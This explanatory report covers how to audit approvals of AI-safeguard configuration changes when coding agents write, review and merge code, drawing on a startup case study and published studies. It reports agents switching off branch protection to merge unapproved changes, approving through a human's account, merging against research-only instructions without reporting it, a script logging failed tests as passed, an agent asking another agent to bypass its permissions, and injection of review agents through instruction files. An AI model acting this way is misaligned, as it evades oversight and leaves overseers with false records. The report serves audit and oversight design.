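It also distinguished failed controls from missing records. Of the 24 merges that failed from 28 September onwards, 20 had positive evidence against them, such as an approval dated after the merge or a failed test. Nobody approved the other four. Submitted reviews are permanent, so a missing review is good evidence that none was submitted. A missing test result is much weaker evidence, because test results now expire. At the default setting, Bashi AI's first results would start to disappear on 19 October, three days after the study's cutoff.

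### How merges escaped the rule

At 12:59 UTC on 25 September, an agent session extended the approval rule to administrators. At 14:03 another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule at 16:19. The company merged ten pull requests that day, and none had an approval.

The gaps then became shorter. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From 30 September, during a recorded emergency change to fix security problems, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turned it back on right after. Manji found these gaps in the transcripts, which contained the agents' commands.

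These switches account for 17 of the 18 merges that failed the check during the transition. The other merge went into a working branch that had no rule. People later approved 14 of the 18, but never the remaining four.

Four of the merges also lacked a passing test. On 1 October someone re-ran a failed job, and the merge script then read each pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required test. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. The company's change log recorded all four as "green", although the required test had failed on three and hadn't started on the fourth. The failure came from a date-dependent test that was also failing on `main`, so the changes themselves may have been harmless. But an investigator who relied on the change log would have wrongly reported that all four had passed. The company changed the script to read the result of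 the required test on the exact revision.

All six failures after 3 October came from the seven merges that an agent made into unprotected branches in under a minute. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. The agent then merged from the top down. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so the approval on that pull request was for an earlier revision by the time the agent reached it. Tests on the six new revisions began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

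The merges didn't break the company's policy, but GitHub's history attributes all seven to the technical lead, even though an agent planned and ran them. An export of the approvals without their revision hashes would also hide that six of them were stale.

The check can't detect a conditional approval. In the two cases at Bashi AI, the unmet condition was to fix a wrong figure that would otherwise have looked valid. Those merges came just after the study's cutoff, so they aren't among the 786, but the check would have counted their approvals as unconditional. An investigator therefore also has to read the text of each review.

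### The 71 approvals that an agent submitted

Manji's most important result is that 71 of the 263 merges into `main` that passed the check, or 27%, rested only on approvals from the lead's account, and an agent session had submitted all of those approvals. The other 192 merges had a valid approval from an engineer's account.

GitHub's records look the same whether a person or an agent approved the change. Each approval names an account, a revision and a time, and the account isn't the author's. Manji could tell the difference only by searching about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approved or merged pull requests, then matching those commands to events on GitHub. A hand check of 15 approvals and 15 merges found one error, a merge that Manji had matched to the wrong agent command.

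From 28 September onwards, the lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. In most cases the agent used a script that checked that the tests had passed on the latest revision and then approved. On 57 of the 71 merges, the change also carried agent markers. In those cases, an agent had therefore helped write the change and another agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one person checking another's work.

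Manji made some of the decisions and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. Nobody recorded which of the 71 Manji decided, and it is now impossible to tell. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

The account that merged a change is no better as evidence of a decision. On 19 August an agent merged two pull requests despite instructions to do research and take no action. Its report didn't mention the merges, so the team learned of them from a routine query.

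The 192 merges with an engineer's approval are not a clean comparison group either, because agents may have submitted some of those approvals too. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so the only evidence on this comes from the engineers.

### What the engineers said about their reviews

Manji sent five questions to the two engineers on 18 October, and both answered. Manji asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether they read and understood every changed line of agents' work. One answered 3 and the other 4. The engineer who answered 3 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

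That engineer also used review agents, which read the changes, ran tests and drafted the review. The engineer checked the agents' findings and the final text, then decided whether to approve. This is a real human decision, but the engineer could miss anything the agents missed.

The engineers were less sure whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request, and rated their knowledge of this 2 and 3. One said it made no difference, because they checked the findings against real data either way.

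Both thought that reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local computer, although it had passed in the company's automated system. The other mentioned trying extreme values. Ben could do something similar for Ana's edit by running real chemistry questions that score from 0.70 to 0.90 and reading the answers. If he kept the results, an investigator would have much better evidence than his click that he had considered the decision.

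Two people can't represent engineers in general, and they may have been less critical because Manji is their manager. Still, their answers help explain why an approval record gives so little information about the work behind it.

### How far the study's results apply

The study covers one startup with three engineers and one repository, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. The changes were to ordinary product code, so the study can't show whether reviewers would read a classifier threshold more carefully than a page layout, or less carefully because it is only one line. The percentages therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for other companies.

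Manji also directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to describe and wrote the paper with help from Claude. This is a conflict of interest, though many of the findings are unflattering to the company. The evidence would be stronger if another engineer re-ran the check independently. Manji plans to release the scripts but not the transcripts, so outsiders won't be able to verify the figure of 71.

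The history of the rules is less certain than the counts of approvals and tests. Manji had no programmatic access to the audit log and relied instead on transcripts and the company's change log. The transcripts can't show changes made on GitHub's website. Agents helped write the change log, and the four false passes also appeared there. No auditor has tested the evidence, and Manji is only predicting how a SOC 2 auditor would treat the 71 approvals.

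None of this weakens the main finding much. One company's case is enough to show that GitHub can record a valid approval from a person's account even when an agent submitted it, and that the record doesn't show who made the decision.

### Five findings an investigator may report

"Approved" and "not approved" are too crude for cases like these. An investigator can use five findings instead.

| Finding | When it applies | Example |
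|---|---|---|
| Approved before production | An authorised person other than the author accepted the exact setting before it took effect | Ben approves 0.90 himself at 14:10, and it goes live at 14:20 |
| Approved; order not shown | The approval matches the live setting, but the records don't show which came first | Ben approves 0.90 at 14:10, but the servers logged only the date on which they loaded it |
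| Approved afterwards | The approval matches, but came after the setting took effect | Ben approves 0.90 at 15:10 |
| Approved by an account; decision not shown | The account's approval matches, but an agent or script may have made the decision | The 71 merges at Bashi AI |
| Authorship only | The records identify who made the change, but contain no approval of the live setting | Ben approves 0.75 at 14:02 and never reviews 0.90 |

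In the first example, Ben approves four minutes after the merge. Ana has still broken the branch rule, which the report should mention separately, but two people accepted the setting before any user was exposed to it.

This distinction affects the late approvals at Bashi AI. Manji counted an approval as late if it came after the merge, but most of the late ones were for merges into `main`, where changes reached users only with a later release. Some of those changes may have been approved before they reached production. One of the company's production releases was approved after deployment, since the merge deployed it automatically and the approval came five hours later.

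The fourth finding can apply even when the order is certain. For the 71 merges, the investigator could report that the account approved the right revision before the merge, but that the records don't show whether a person made the decision. To report "approved before production" for Ana's company, the investigator should ask Ben whether he made the decision and find out whether any agent or script could use his account. Ben's word alone is weak evidence if he would be blamed for a missing approval. Stronger evidence has to come from how the company sets up its accounts.

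"Authorship only" doesn't prove that nobody agreed to the change. Ben might have approved it by phone or in another system, or the record may have expired. The report should list the places the investigator searched and any records that no longer existed.

The finding for the incident on 1 October is "approved afterwards", provided Ben gave the second approval himself. The report could read: "The threshold of 0.90 took effect at 14:20 UTC. Ben approved it at 15:10. His earlier approval, at 14:02, was for a threshold of 0.75."

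## Establishing who decided when AI agents review or approve

At Bashi AI, agents submitted the approvals for 71 merges through the technical lead's account, and nobody can now tell which of those merges a person decided to approve. The same could happen at Ana's company if Ben lets an agent use his GitHub account.

Suppose an export shows that Ben's account approved the 0.90 threshold at 14:10, ten minutes before it went live. Any of the four events in the table could have produced that entry.

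| What happened | Who judged the change | Evidence that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben read the edit and approved it | Ben | A signature from a key that no agent can use, and any tests he ran himself |
| An agent reviewed the edit, and Ben approved it after checking the findings | Ben, relying partly on the agent | The agent's report, and a note from Ben of what he checked |
| Ben decided, and an agent submitted the approval for him | Ben | A message from Ben that names the revision, in a system the agent can't edit |
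| An agent decided, and submitted the approval through Ben's account | The agent | A transcript with the agent's review and its approval command, but no decision from Ben |

The hardest question is whether an agent passed on Ben's decision or made its own, because it runs the same command either way. The investigator should find that command in the agent's transcript and read what came before it. If Ben wrote "I've read 4c1e and 0.90 is fine, approve it" at 14:08, the decision was his. If he wrote "approve anything that passes its tests" that morning, he set a general rule, and no person judged this threshold.

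Most of the agent approvals that Manji traced at Bashi AI came from a script that required tests to pass but did not require a person to make a decision. Passing tests would show only that 0.90 is a valid number, not whether it is acceptable.

GitHub's audit log doesn't establish whether Ben or an agent approved the change. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), which compares the documentation of four coding agents with the terms that govern them, reports that the log shows that a review was submitted but not whether it was an approval. The investigator has to match the log entry to the review itself. Network addresses and API records can help, but they don't prove who acted, because Ben might have used a command-line tool himself or an agent might have controlled his browser.

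Even if Ben clicked the button, the click doesn't show how much he read and how much he left to an agent. An investigator can only learn this by asking him, preferably within days.

Some reviewers disclose an agent's part in the text of the review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, describes a pull request to the open-source project crewAI. Two minutes after the pull request was opened, a collaborator's account posted a comment that began "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". Without that sentence, the comment would have looked like the collaborator's own work.

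### Copilot's approvals

An agent that approves under its own name leaves a clearer record. On 1 September 2026, GitHub released a preview in which Copilot, its AI coding assistant, can submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, the feature is off by default, and administrators control it at three levels:

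- Enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere or let each organisation choose.
- Organisation administrators can turn it on or off for all their repositories, turn it on for some, or let repository administrators choose.
- Repository administrators can turn it on or off, and can limit the file paths that Copilot may approve.

If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. Copilot doesn't review the new commits automatically unless the team has configured it to.

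Every Copilot review also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count towards the merge requirements, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as an approval. In July 2026, GitHub still said in its guide that Copilot always left a "comment" review, so an export that shows a Copilot approval from that month needs an explanation.

Ana's company should exclude its safeguard files from the paths that Copilot may approve. Otherwise, Copilot's approval would add to the approval count just as Ben's would, even though the full record lists them separately.

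Copilot's instructions create another risk because, according to GitHub, Copilot reads them from the branch under review, not the branch the change will enter. Ana could therefore add "treat threshold increases as routine" to the instructions in the same pull request that raises the threshold, and Copilot would review the increase under her rule. A team can put these instructions in the `.github` directory, but Copilot also reads files such as `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`, so the team should assign human code owners to all these files.

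Copilot can also write changes. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a user asks Copilot for a change, that user's approval of the pull request won't count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. Manji described this rule as current in October 2026, after Copilot's approvals had launched. GitHub did not state in its September announcement whether Copilot's own approval could count on a change that Copilot wrote. A company should test this before it turns on Copilot's approvals.

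The rule covers only GitHub's own coding agent. Suppose Ana asks another company's agent, which has its own GitHub account, to raise the threshold. The agent opens the pull request and Ana approves it. GitHub stops people from approving their own pull requests, but this one belongs to the agent's account, so her approval can count. The record then shows two accounts, even though Ana was the only person involved.

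### Counting the people

SLSA's two-party rule counts only humans, so whether an agent's change meets the rule depends on who submitted it as well as who approved it. The table shows how many people agreed to a change that Ana's agent wrote.

| Approver | Ana read the change and submitted it | The agent submitted it without Ana reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | One: Ana | One: Ana |
| Ben | Two: Ana and Ben | One: Ben |
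| A second agent | One: Ana | None |

Only one combination satisfies the rule. If the agent is the uploader, SLSA requires two trusted reviewers, so Ben counts as one and Ana still has to approve the final revision.

The rule requires agreement to the final revision, so Ana didn't approve the change just by giving the agent its task. She may have asked only for "fewer false alarms on chemistry questions" and never seen the number 0.90.

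If the agent used Ana's account, the record will look as though she submitted the change, whether or not she read it. The company can exempt an agent from review as a "trusted robot", but the exemption doesn't increase the number of people who approved the change. An agent that follows Ana's prompts is a poor candidate for this exemption because she alone can steer what it writes.

### How often people review agents' changes

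Public records suggest that people often leave no visible review of agents' work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review and another 7,625 had reviews only from agents, together about 84% of the sample.

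Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had silently approved them. They caution that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment, so the figure may include changes that a person checked. The remaining 16% don't all represent careful human review, because visible human participation included remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and commands telling an agent to fix something.

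In repositories that contained pull requests written by both agents and people, people visibly participated in the two kinds at similar rates (30.1% for agents' and 30.8% for people's). But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's.

Studies of approvals and merges found larger gaps between agents' and people's pull requests. In *Merged, Not Measured*, someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that, among merged pull requests, the account that submitted the request also merged it in 77.5% of agent cases and 57.6% of human cases.

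Merge records don't always show who decided to merge. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five AI coding tools and found 54 that an automated account had merged. A person had reviewed 33 of them first, so the software probably carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the event logs don't show whether a person had told GitHub to merge them once the tests passed or an agent had acted alone.

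Chung and Hassan concluded that people still hold almost all merge authority. But they identified people and agents from account types and names, which doesn't work when an agent uses a person's account. From 28 September, 317 merges were made from the lead's account at Bashi AI, and Manji traced the merge command or script for 262 of them to an agent. Chung and Hassan's method would probably count all 317 as human merges. Their study may therefore understate how often agents merge, though nobody knows by how much.

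### How Anthropic and Vercel use agent approvals

Anthropic and Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, have described how they let agents approve some changes. Both accounts are self-reported, and both companies sell AI tools for software developers.

In August 2026, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company sorts its code by risk and decides where to automate approval. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, the company logs each automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted by risk. New review agents start in "shadow mode", in which their comments need human approval, and the security team tests the agents by trying to insert malicious changes.

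Clinton writes that engineers own "final approval", but also that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Final approval may therefore mean being responsible for the result without approving each change. An auditor would need to know the size of the human sample and whether system prompts and classifier thresholds require strict human approval, but Clinton doesn't state either.

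According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an agent now reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests in one repository, which holds the company's marketing site, sign-up flow and dashboards. A language model labels each pull request as high or low risk. The agent approves the low-risk ones, and a person must approve the rest. Regardless of the model's label, pull requests that change 100 or more files always count as high risk, and changes to files with designated code owners always need a person's approval.

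During the trial, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped human review, and Vercel reverted none of them. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people reviewed. The median time to merge was 0.5 hours without review and 2.3 hours with it.

These results are encouraging for ordinary website changes, but changes weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Engineers could ask for a review, and may have when a change worried them. Reverts are also a poor way to judge changes to safeguards, because someone has to notice the damage first. If Ana's threshold let harmful answers through, the chatbot would keep working and might even draw fewer complaints.

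Vercel's model labelled 92% of security changes as high risk, so about 8% could have skipped human review unless another rule applied. The model also defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines. Ana's edit only replaces one number with another, so it may contain very little such evidence. The code-owner rule would be more reliable because it depends on the file's location, not on how the model interprets the edit.

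Vercel checks its agents by tracking reverts and rollbacks each week and letting engineers report wrong labels, while Anthropic has people re-examine a sample of approvals. Sampling is better for safeguard configuration because it can find a bad change before anyone reports harm. But it happens after approval, so it can't establish two-person control over the change.

### Should an agent's approval count?

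Speed is the most obvious argument for having AI agents review or approve changes. Copilot usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds, according to GitHub. Vercel's average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

Agents can also apply the same checks to every change, at any hour, which people often fail to do. Before its trial, Vercel found that people had approved more than half of its pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. During the trial, the only rollback linked to an incident was of a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had then approved.

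Agents also find defects. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Clinton estimates that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. This is the company's own estimate in hindsight, and Clinton doesn't report how many false alarms the reviews produce.

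An agent that reviews another agent's work may share its blind spots. Suppose Ana's agent is asked to make the classifier stricter and raises the threshold to 0.90, wrongly assuming that a higher number means more blocking. A reviewer built on the same model could easily make the same mistake. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. They didn't measure whether people also reviewed these changes.

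Anthropic uses several review agents with narrow tasks and separate contexts, and Clinton writes that they don't share biases. Separate contexts probably help, but agents built on the same model can still share errors from its training.

The author of a change can also try to manipulate the reviewing agent through the text of the change. Vercel removes invisible characters that could hide instructions, and tests its model against three kinds of attack before every deployment. But Vercel acknowledges research in which attackers got past 12 published defences in 71% to 100% of attempts.

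Accountability is harder to assign. Farrag and Saber found that the terms of Cursor, a coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. But Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates a change itself and approves it if the risk is below a set level. The documents they collected describe no record that would show the user had made this evaluation. If such an agent approved Ana's threshold, the user would be answerable for a judgement that no person had made.

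Reviewers seem to notice when ownership of a change is unclear. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause their review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. The survey measured what people said they would do rather than their actual behavior.

An agent's approval may still satisfy some audits. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a consistent, documented process, not necessarily human review. Manji notes that SOC 2 doesn't prescribe two-person review. But a company that promises two-person control can't count an agent as one of the two people.

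AI agents should review changes to safeguard configuration, but their approvals shouldn't count. These changes are usually a small part of a company's work, so waiting for a person to approve them causes little delay, and a mistake can harm users for weeks before anyone notices.

### A design that keeps the decision with people

Most of the design below follows Manji's recommendations, which Bashi AI had not yet tested when Manji wrote the paper. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account.

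Each agent should have its own GitHub identity, with only the permissions its job needs. This makes the record clearer but doesn't stop an agent from approving, because GitHub's permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. The company should therefore require approval from a code owner for every safeguard file, and make sure the owners' list and the teams on it contain only people.

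No agent should hold credentials that let it approve as a person. This is easy to get wrong, since an agent on Ben's laptop may be able to run any command Ben can, including commands in GitHub's command-line tool if he has logged in. The company should run agents on separate machines with their own credentials, and Ben should approve in a browser that no agent controls. The key that signs his approvals should be on a device he has to touch to sign.

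The company also has to consider that an agent may ask another agent to do something it isn't permitted to do itself. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. If any agent held Ben's approval credentials, another agent might get an approval by asking it.

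Only people should be able to change the branch rules and the list of code owners. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. Written instructions are not enough to stop agents from making these changes. Bashi AI gave its agents 45 standing corrections. Technical controls fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, and the other 35 existed only as text.

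The company should also state what an approval means. One engineer at Bashi AI checked an agent's findings without reading every line. That may be enough for a change to a page layout. For safeguard files, Ana's company could use this statement: "I have read every changed line, I understand the effect on users, and I accept it for the public service."

With these controls in place, Ana's next edit would go through four steps:

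1. Ana's agent changes the threshold and pushes the commit under its own identity.
2. Ana reads the edit and opens the pull request herself. GitHub then treats it as hers and won't let her approve it.
3. A review agent runs a set of chemistry questions against the new threshold and posts the results as a comment.
4. Ben reads the edit and the results, and approves with credentials that only he can use.

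The record then shows which agents did the work and which two people accepted it. It can't prove that Ben paid attention, so the company should occasionally ask reviewers what they read themselves and what they left to agents.

### Why an agent's note is weak evidence

An agent's note doesn't prove that a person approved a change. A team might find it convenient to let agents keep using people's accounts and explain each approval in a note, such as "Ben approved this by chat at 14:08, session 7731", but an agent could write the same note if Ben had never replied. It could also mistake Ben's "looks fine" about a page layout for consent to the threshold.

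An investigator can use the session number to find the right transcript. But unless GitHub ties the number to a separate agent identity, it is, like the rest of the note, only the agent's own claim. The note counts as evidence only if it leads to a record that the agent could not have created or changed, such as Ben's signature on the exact revision.

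## Auditing a period of changes from outside

The investigator of the 1 October incident had to find out whether a second person had approved one threshold before it reached users. An auditor who arrives at Ana's company in January 2027 has to judge whether the company designed the chatbot's approval rule well and whether the rule worked throughout 2026.

An auditor can reach different conclusions about how a control is designed and how it worked in practice. A rule that lets every administrator merge without approval is badly designed even if no administrator ever does so, and a rule without that gap can still fail if someone switches it off for two hours in September. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, so a client who wants to know about September needs a Type 2 report covering that month.

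In an audit, the population is every change in the period to which the rule should have applied. Completeness means no such change is missing from the auditor's list. A sample is the set of changes the auditor selects for testing. An exception is a tested change for which the control failed, or for which the company can't show that it worked.

Completeness matters most, because testing can't find a problem with a change that isn't on the list.

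### What the standards ask

Under SOC 2's change management criterion, CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, according to Manji, Bashi AI's technical lead. The criterion doesn't require review by a second person. Bashi AI offers its GitHub approvals as evidence, but another company could choose something else. A clean SOC 2 report therefore provides little evidence of two-person control over system prompts unless the company's description of its controls includes a two-person rule that covers prompts.

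Two controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, are closer to what Ana's company needs, but they also leave important choices to the organisation.

| Standard | What it asks for | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Controlled authorisation, testing, approval and implementation of changes | Whether a second person must approve |
| NIST CM-5(4) | Dual authorisation for changes to selected components and information | Whether safeguard configuration is among them |
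| NIST AU-10 | Strong evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed an action | Which actions need this evidence |

A company that applies CM-5(4) only to its network equipment can claim the control while still letting one engineer change classifier thresholds alone. The auditor should ask for the company's list of what the control covers.

The two NIST controls also differ on AI agents. If an agent approves Ana's edit through Ben's account, a reliable record of the agent's action could satisfy AU-10, which allows for a process acting on a person's behalf. The record wouldn't satisfy CM-5(4) unless Ben made the decision, because dual authorisation requires two people. An optional enhancement to AU-10 involves checking that a reviewer's identity is still bound to the information they reviewed when that information moves between security domains. The company could apply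 the same idea by checking Ben's signature against the exact settings being deployed.

### Building the population

The auditor should start from the records of what reached users: deployment records, the digests that servers logged, edits in cloud consoles, the feature-flag tool's history and the log of any database that holds prompts. GitHub's list of merged pull requests is easy to export, but it leaves out changes made without a pull request.

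One deployment may include many changes, and the auditor has to list each one. At Bashi AI, six merges into working branches had stale approvals, but they would fall outside the population of changes being audited because the approval rule never covered those branches.

The auditor then matches the production records to pull requests in both directions. Suppose each pull request at Ana's company makes one change, and the comparison for 2026 gives these results:

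| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Safeguard changes in the production records | 212 |
| Changes with a merged pull request | 203 |
| Console edits without a pull request | 6 |
| Feature-flag edits without a pull request | 2 |
| Old packages that someone redeployed without a new approval | 1 |
| Merged pull requests that never took effect | 4 |

GitHub lists 207 pull requests, of which 203 took effect. If someone other than the author approved each of them at some point, the company can truthfully report that 100% of its pull requests have an approval. That figure leaves out nine changes that reached users without a pull request, and it may include approvals that came too late.

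The four unused pull requests need an explanation too. Newer edits may have replaced them before the next deployment, or the deployment records may be incomplete.

Manji made part of this comparison at Bashi AI by checking the history of `main` and the production branch against the merged pull requests. Seven commits had reached `main` directly, all on 21 and 22 July, while the company was setting up the repository. Every later commit on `main` came from a pull request, and every commit on production either was a release merge or had already passed through `main`. This is good evidence about changes made through Git, but it can't show edits made in a console.

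When JFrog's reporting service can't link a commit in a release to a merged pull request, it lists the commit as unresolved. An auditor can treat these commits as possible exceptions. The service collects its evidence after a version has moved to the next stage and doesn't block the move, so an unresolved commit may already be live.

Production records can also have gaps, and an auditor can look for them by following each setting's value through the year. Suppose the March record shows the threshold rising from 0.70 to 0.90, and the next record, in June, shows it falling from 0.95 to 0.85. Someone must have raised it from 0.90 to 0.95 in between, and the auditor needs to find out who. The sequence should start with the value on 1 January and end with the value on 31 December. This check won't reveal a change that someone made and reversed between two records, but the servers' logs might,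 if each server logs the digest whenever it loads new settings.

The auditor should also check for missing deployment numbers. If the company has records for deployments 5181 and 5183 but none for 5182, the auditor should ask what happened to it.

Changes by bots belong in the population even if the company exempts the bots from review. Manji reported the merges of Bashi AI's dependency bot separately but still checked them. Before the company began working under the approval rule, 24 of the bot's 51 merges had both a prior approval and a prior passing test. All 12 of its later merges had both.

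The auditor should then separate safeguard files from all others. The company will usually supply a list of safeguard files, but the auditor should test it by asking engineers which settings could weaken a filter and searching the repository for those settings. For example, a file called `timeouts.yaml` might look harmless but contain the value that the chemistry filter uses when its flag tool is unavailable. The auditor should include changes to that value in the safeguard population.

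### Testing the approvals and the rule

With a complete list, the auditor can work through six steps:

1. **Establish what the rule was, and when it changed.** Across Manji's whole study, 411 of 723 merges by people and coding agents passed the check for a prior approval and a prior test, or 57%. That average is misleading because it combines months when administrators could merge without approval with two weeks when nobody could. Results should appear separately for each period and each destination branch.

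2. **Test the design.** In a copy of the repository with the same rules, the auditor can try to merge a harmless change without approval, with a stale approval, and from an administrator's account. The same attempts should follow through the console and the flag tool. Reading the settings is quicker, but it is easy to miss an exemption in another ruleset.

3. **Test each approval.** The auditor can run Manji's check, but for safeguard configuration should also compare each approval with the time the setting took effect.

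4. **Examine every change to the rules.** For each period when someone weakened a rule, the auditor lists the changes that entered the branch during it. At Bashi AI, every unapproved merge into a protected branch between 28 September and 2 October matched a change to branch protection in the agents' transcripts. An unapproved merge without such a match would point to a route that nobody had identified.

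5. **Examine bypasses and emergency changes.** Each bypass should have a complete emergency record and a later review within the deadline. Frequent emergencies also need attention. If Ana's company recorded 40 in a year, engineers may have been using the procedure to avoid waiting for Ben.

6. **Find out who could override the control.** One account at Bashi AI could approve changes, merge them and edit the branch rules. Manji calls this a management-override weakness and notes that it would exist without agents, although agents made overriding quick and routine. An auditor should report such an account even if nobody misused it.

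The contents of a required check can change while its name stays the same. Until 7 October, Bashi AI's required check, `test`, was a single job. The company then split the work into several jobs and kept the name for a final job that starts after the others finish. The auditor should ask what each required check contained in each part of the year, since a pass in March may have covered less than a pass in November.

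### Getting records from their source

A screenshot may hide a filter, a second page or the wrong date range, so the auditor should get read-only access and run the exports personally. Where GitHub limits a record to the organisation's owners, an owner can run the export while the auditor watches. The auditor should save the exact query, the time, the number of entries and a hash of the file, so that someone else can repeat the export and notice any differences.

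The auditor should select changes at random from all the changes made during the period, using a method that somebody else can reproduce. If the company offers 25 approved pull requests as examples, they can help the auditor understand the process, but they aren't a statistical sample because the company could choose its best cases.

Timing can be a bigger problem than access. If the auditor first asks for records on 4 January 2027, GitHub's ruleset history will go back only to early July 2026, and test results only to early October unless the company has extended the default retention period. The auditor would have to judge the first half of the year from any copies the company made.

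It is better for the auditor to collect and store exports starting in the first month of the audit period. Otherwise, the auditor should report separate results for the months where those results are based on the company's own copies.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose the auditor selects *n* changes at random from a very large population in which a share *p* has no approval. Each selected change has a probability of 1 − *p* of having one, so the chance that the sample includes at least one unapproved change is:

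```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If 5% of changes were unapproved, the chance that a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. This chance falls quickly as unapproved changes become rarer.

| Share of changes without approval | Chance that a sample of 25 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2,995 |

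The auditor needs to test fewer changes in a smaller population, because each one tested leaves fewer to test. If 10 of 1,000 changes lack approval, a sample of 258 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one of the 1,000 lacks approval, a sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including it, and the auditor would have to test 950 changes for a 95% chance.

A random sample can contain no unapproved changes even when many exist in the population. If 11% of changes lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would still include none of them about once in 20 attempts. Finding no unapproved changes in a sample of 25 therefore rules out only rates above roughly 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a population of 1,000 changes, over a hundred might still lack approval.

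Sampling from all of the company's changes makes matters worse, because few of them affect safeguards. If the 212 safeguard changes are 2% of the year's 10,600 changes, a random sample of 25 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. The auditor could then report a clean result for change management without having examined any change to a prompt, filter or threshold.

Unapproved changes may also cluster in a few days, as they did at Bashi AI when scripts switched off the rule. An auditor who sampled two changes from each month of a year could easily miss them.

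### Testing every safeguard change

A script can test all 212 safeguard changes, so there is little reason to sample them. Connecting approvals to deployments and console edits takes more work than checking merges, but the company needs those links anyway to investigate incidents.

For most companies, it is safer for an auditor to test every safeguard change than to test one merge and confirm that nobody changed GitHub's branch rules during the year. The shorter test is reasonable if the history of the rules is complete, because the rules are automatic and should treat every merge the same way. But GitHub's ruleset history leaves out the bypass list. An auditor who tested one merge at Bashi AI and looked at the settings the next day could also have missed the ten-second gap in which a script merged a different pull request.

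The auditor also has to test the script, because it could misread test results as Bashi AI's merge script did. The auditor can run it on cases with known answers, such as an approval for an earlier revision followed by a late approval for the final one, a dismissed approval, and a failed test that someone re-ran after the merge. If the company wrote the script, the auditor should read it and run it independently.

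People should examine every exception and a random sample of the changes that passed. They can read the reviews for conditions, check whether the reviewer saw the final settings, and ask how the reviewer reached the decision, none of which the script can do reliably.

A small sample will usually reveal a common problem. A random sample of 25 from Bashi AI's 263 merges into `main` under full enforcement would include, on average, about seven of the 71 that rested only on agent-submitted approvals, and almost certainly at least one. But each of these approvals would look ordinary, so the auditor would notice the problem only by asking who had made the decision.

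Auditors should therefore use scripts to look for rare missing approvals, and interviews and transcripts to judge what the approvals mean.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

New US rules will bring auditors into more AI companies. The three measures below differ in how much access they give auditors, and none specifically mentions records of configuration changes.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Access to configuration change records |
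|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, if they are reasonably necessary for the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Left to each company and its auditor |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and went further than both by requiring an annual independent audit.

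The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit duty to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Ana's company would probably be exempt if it only runs a chatbot on somebody else's model.

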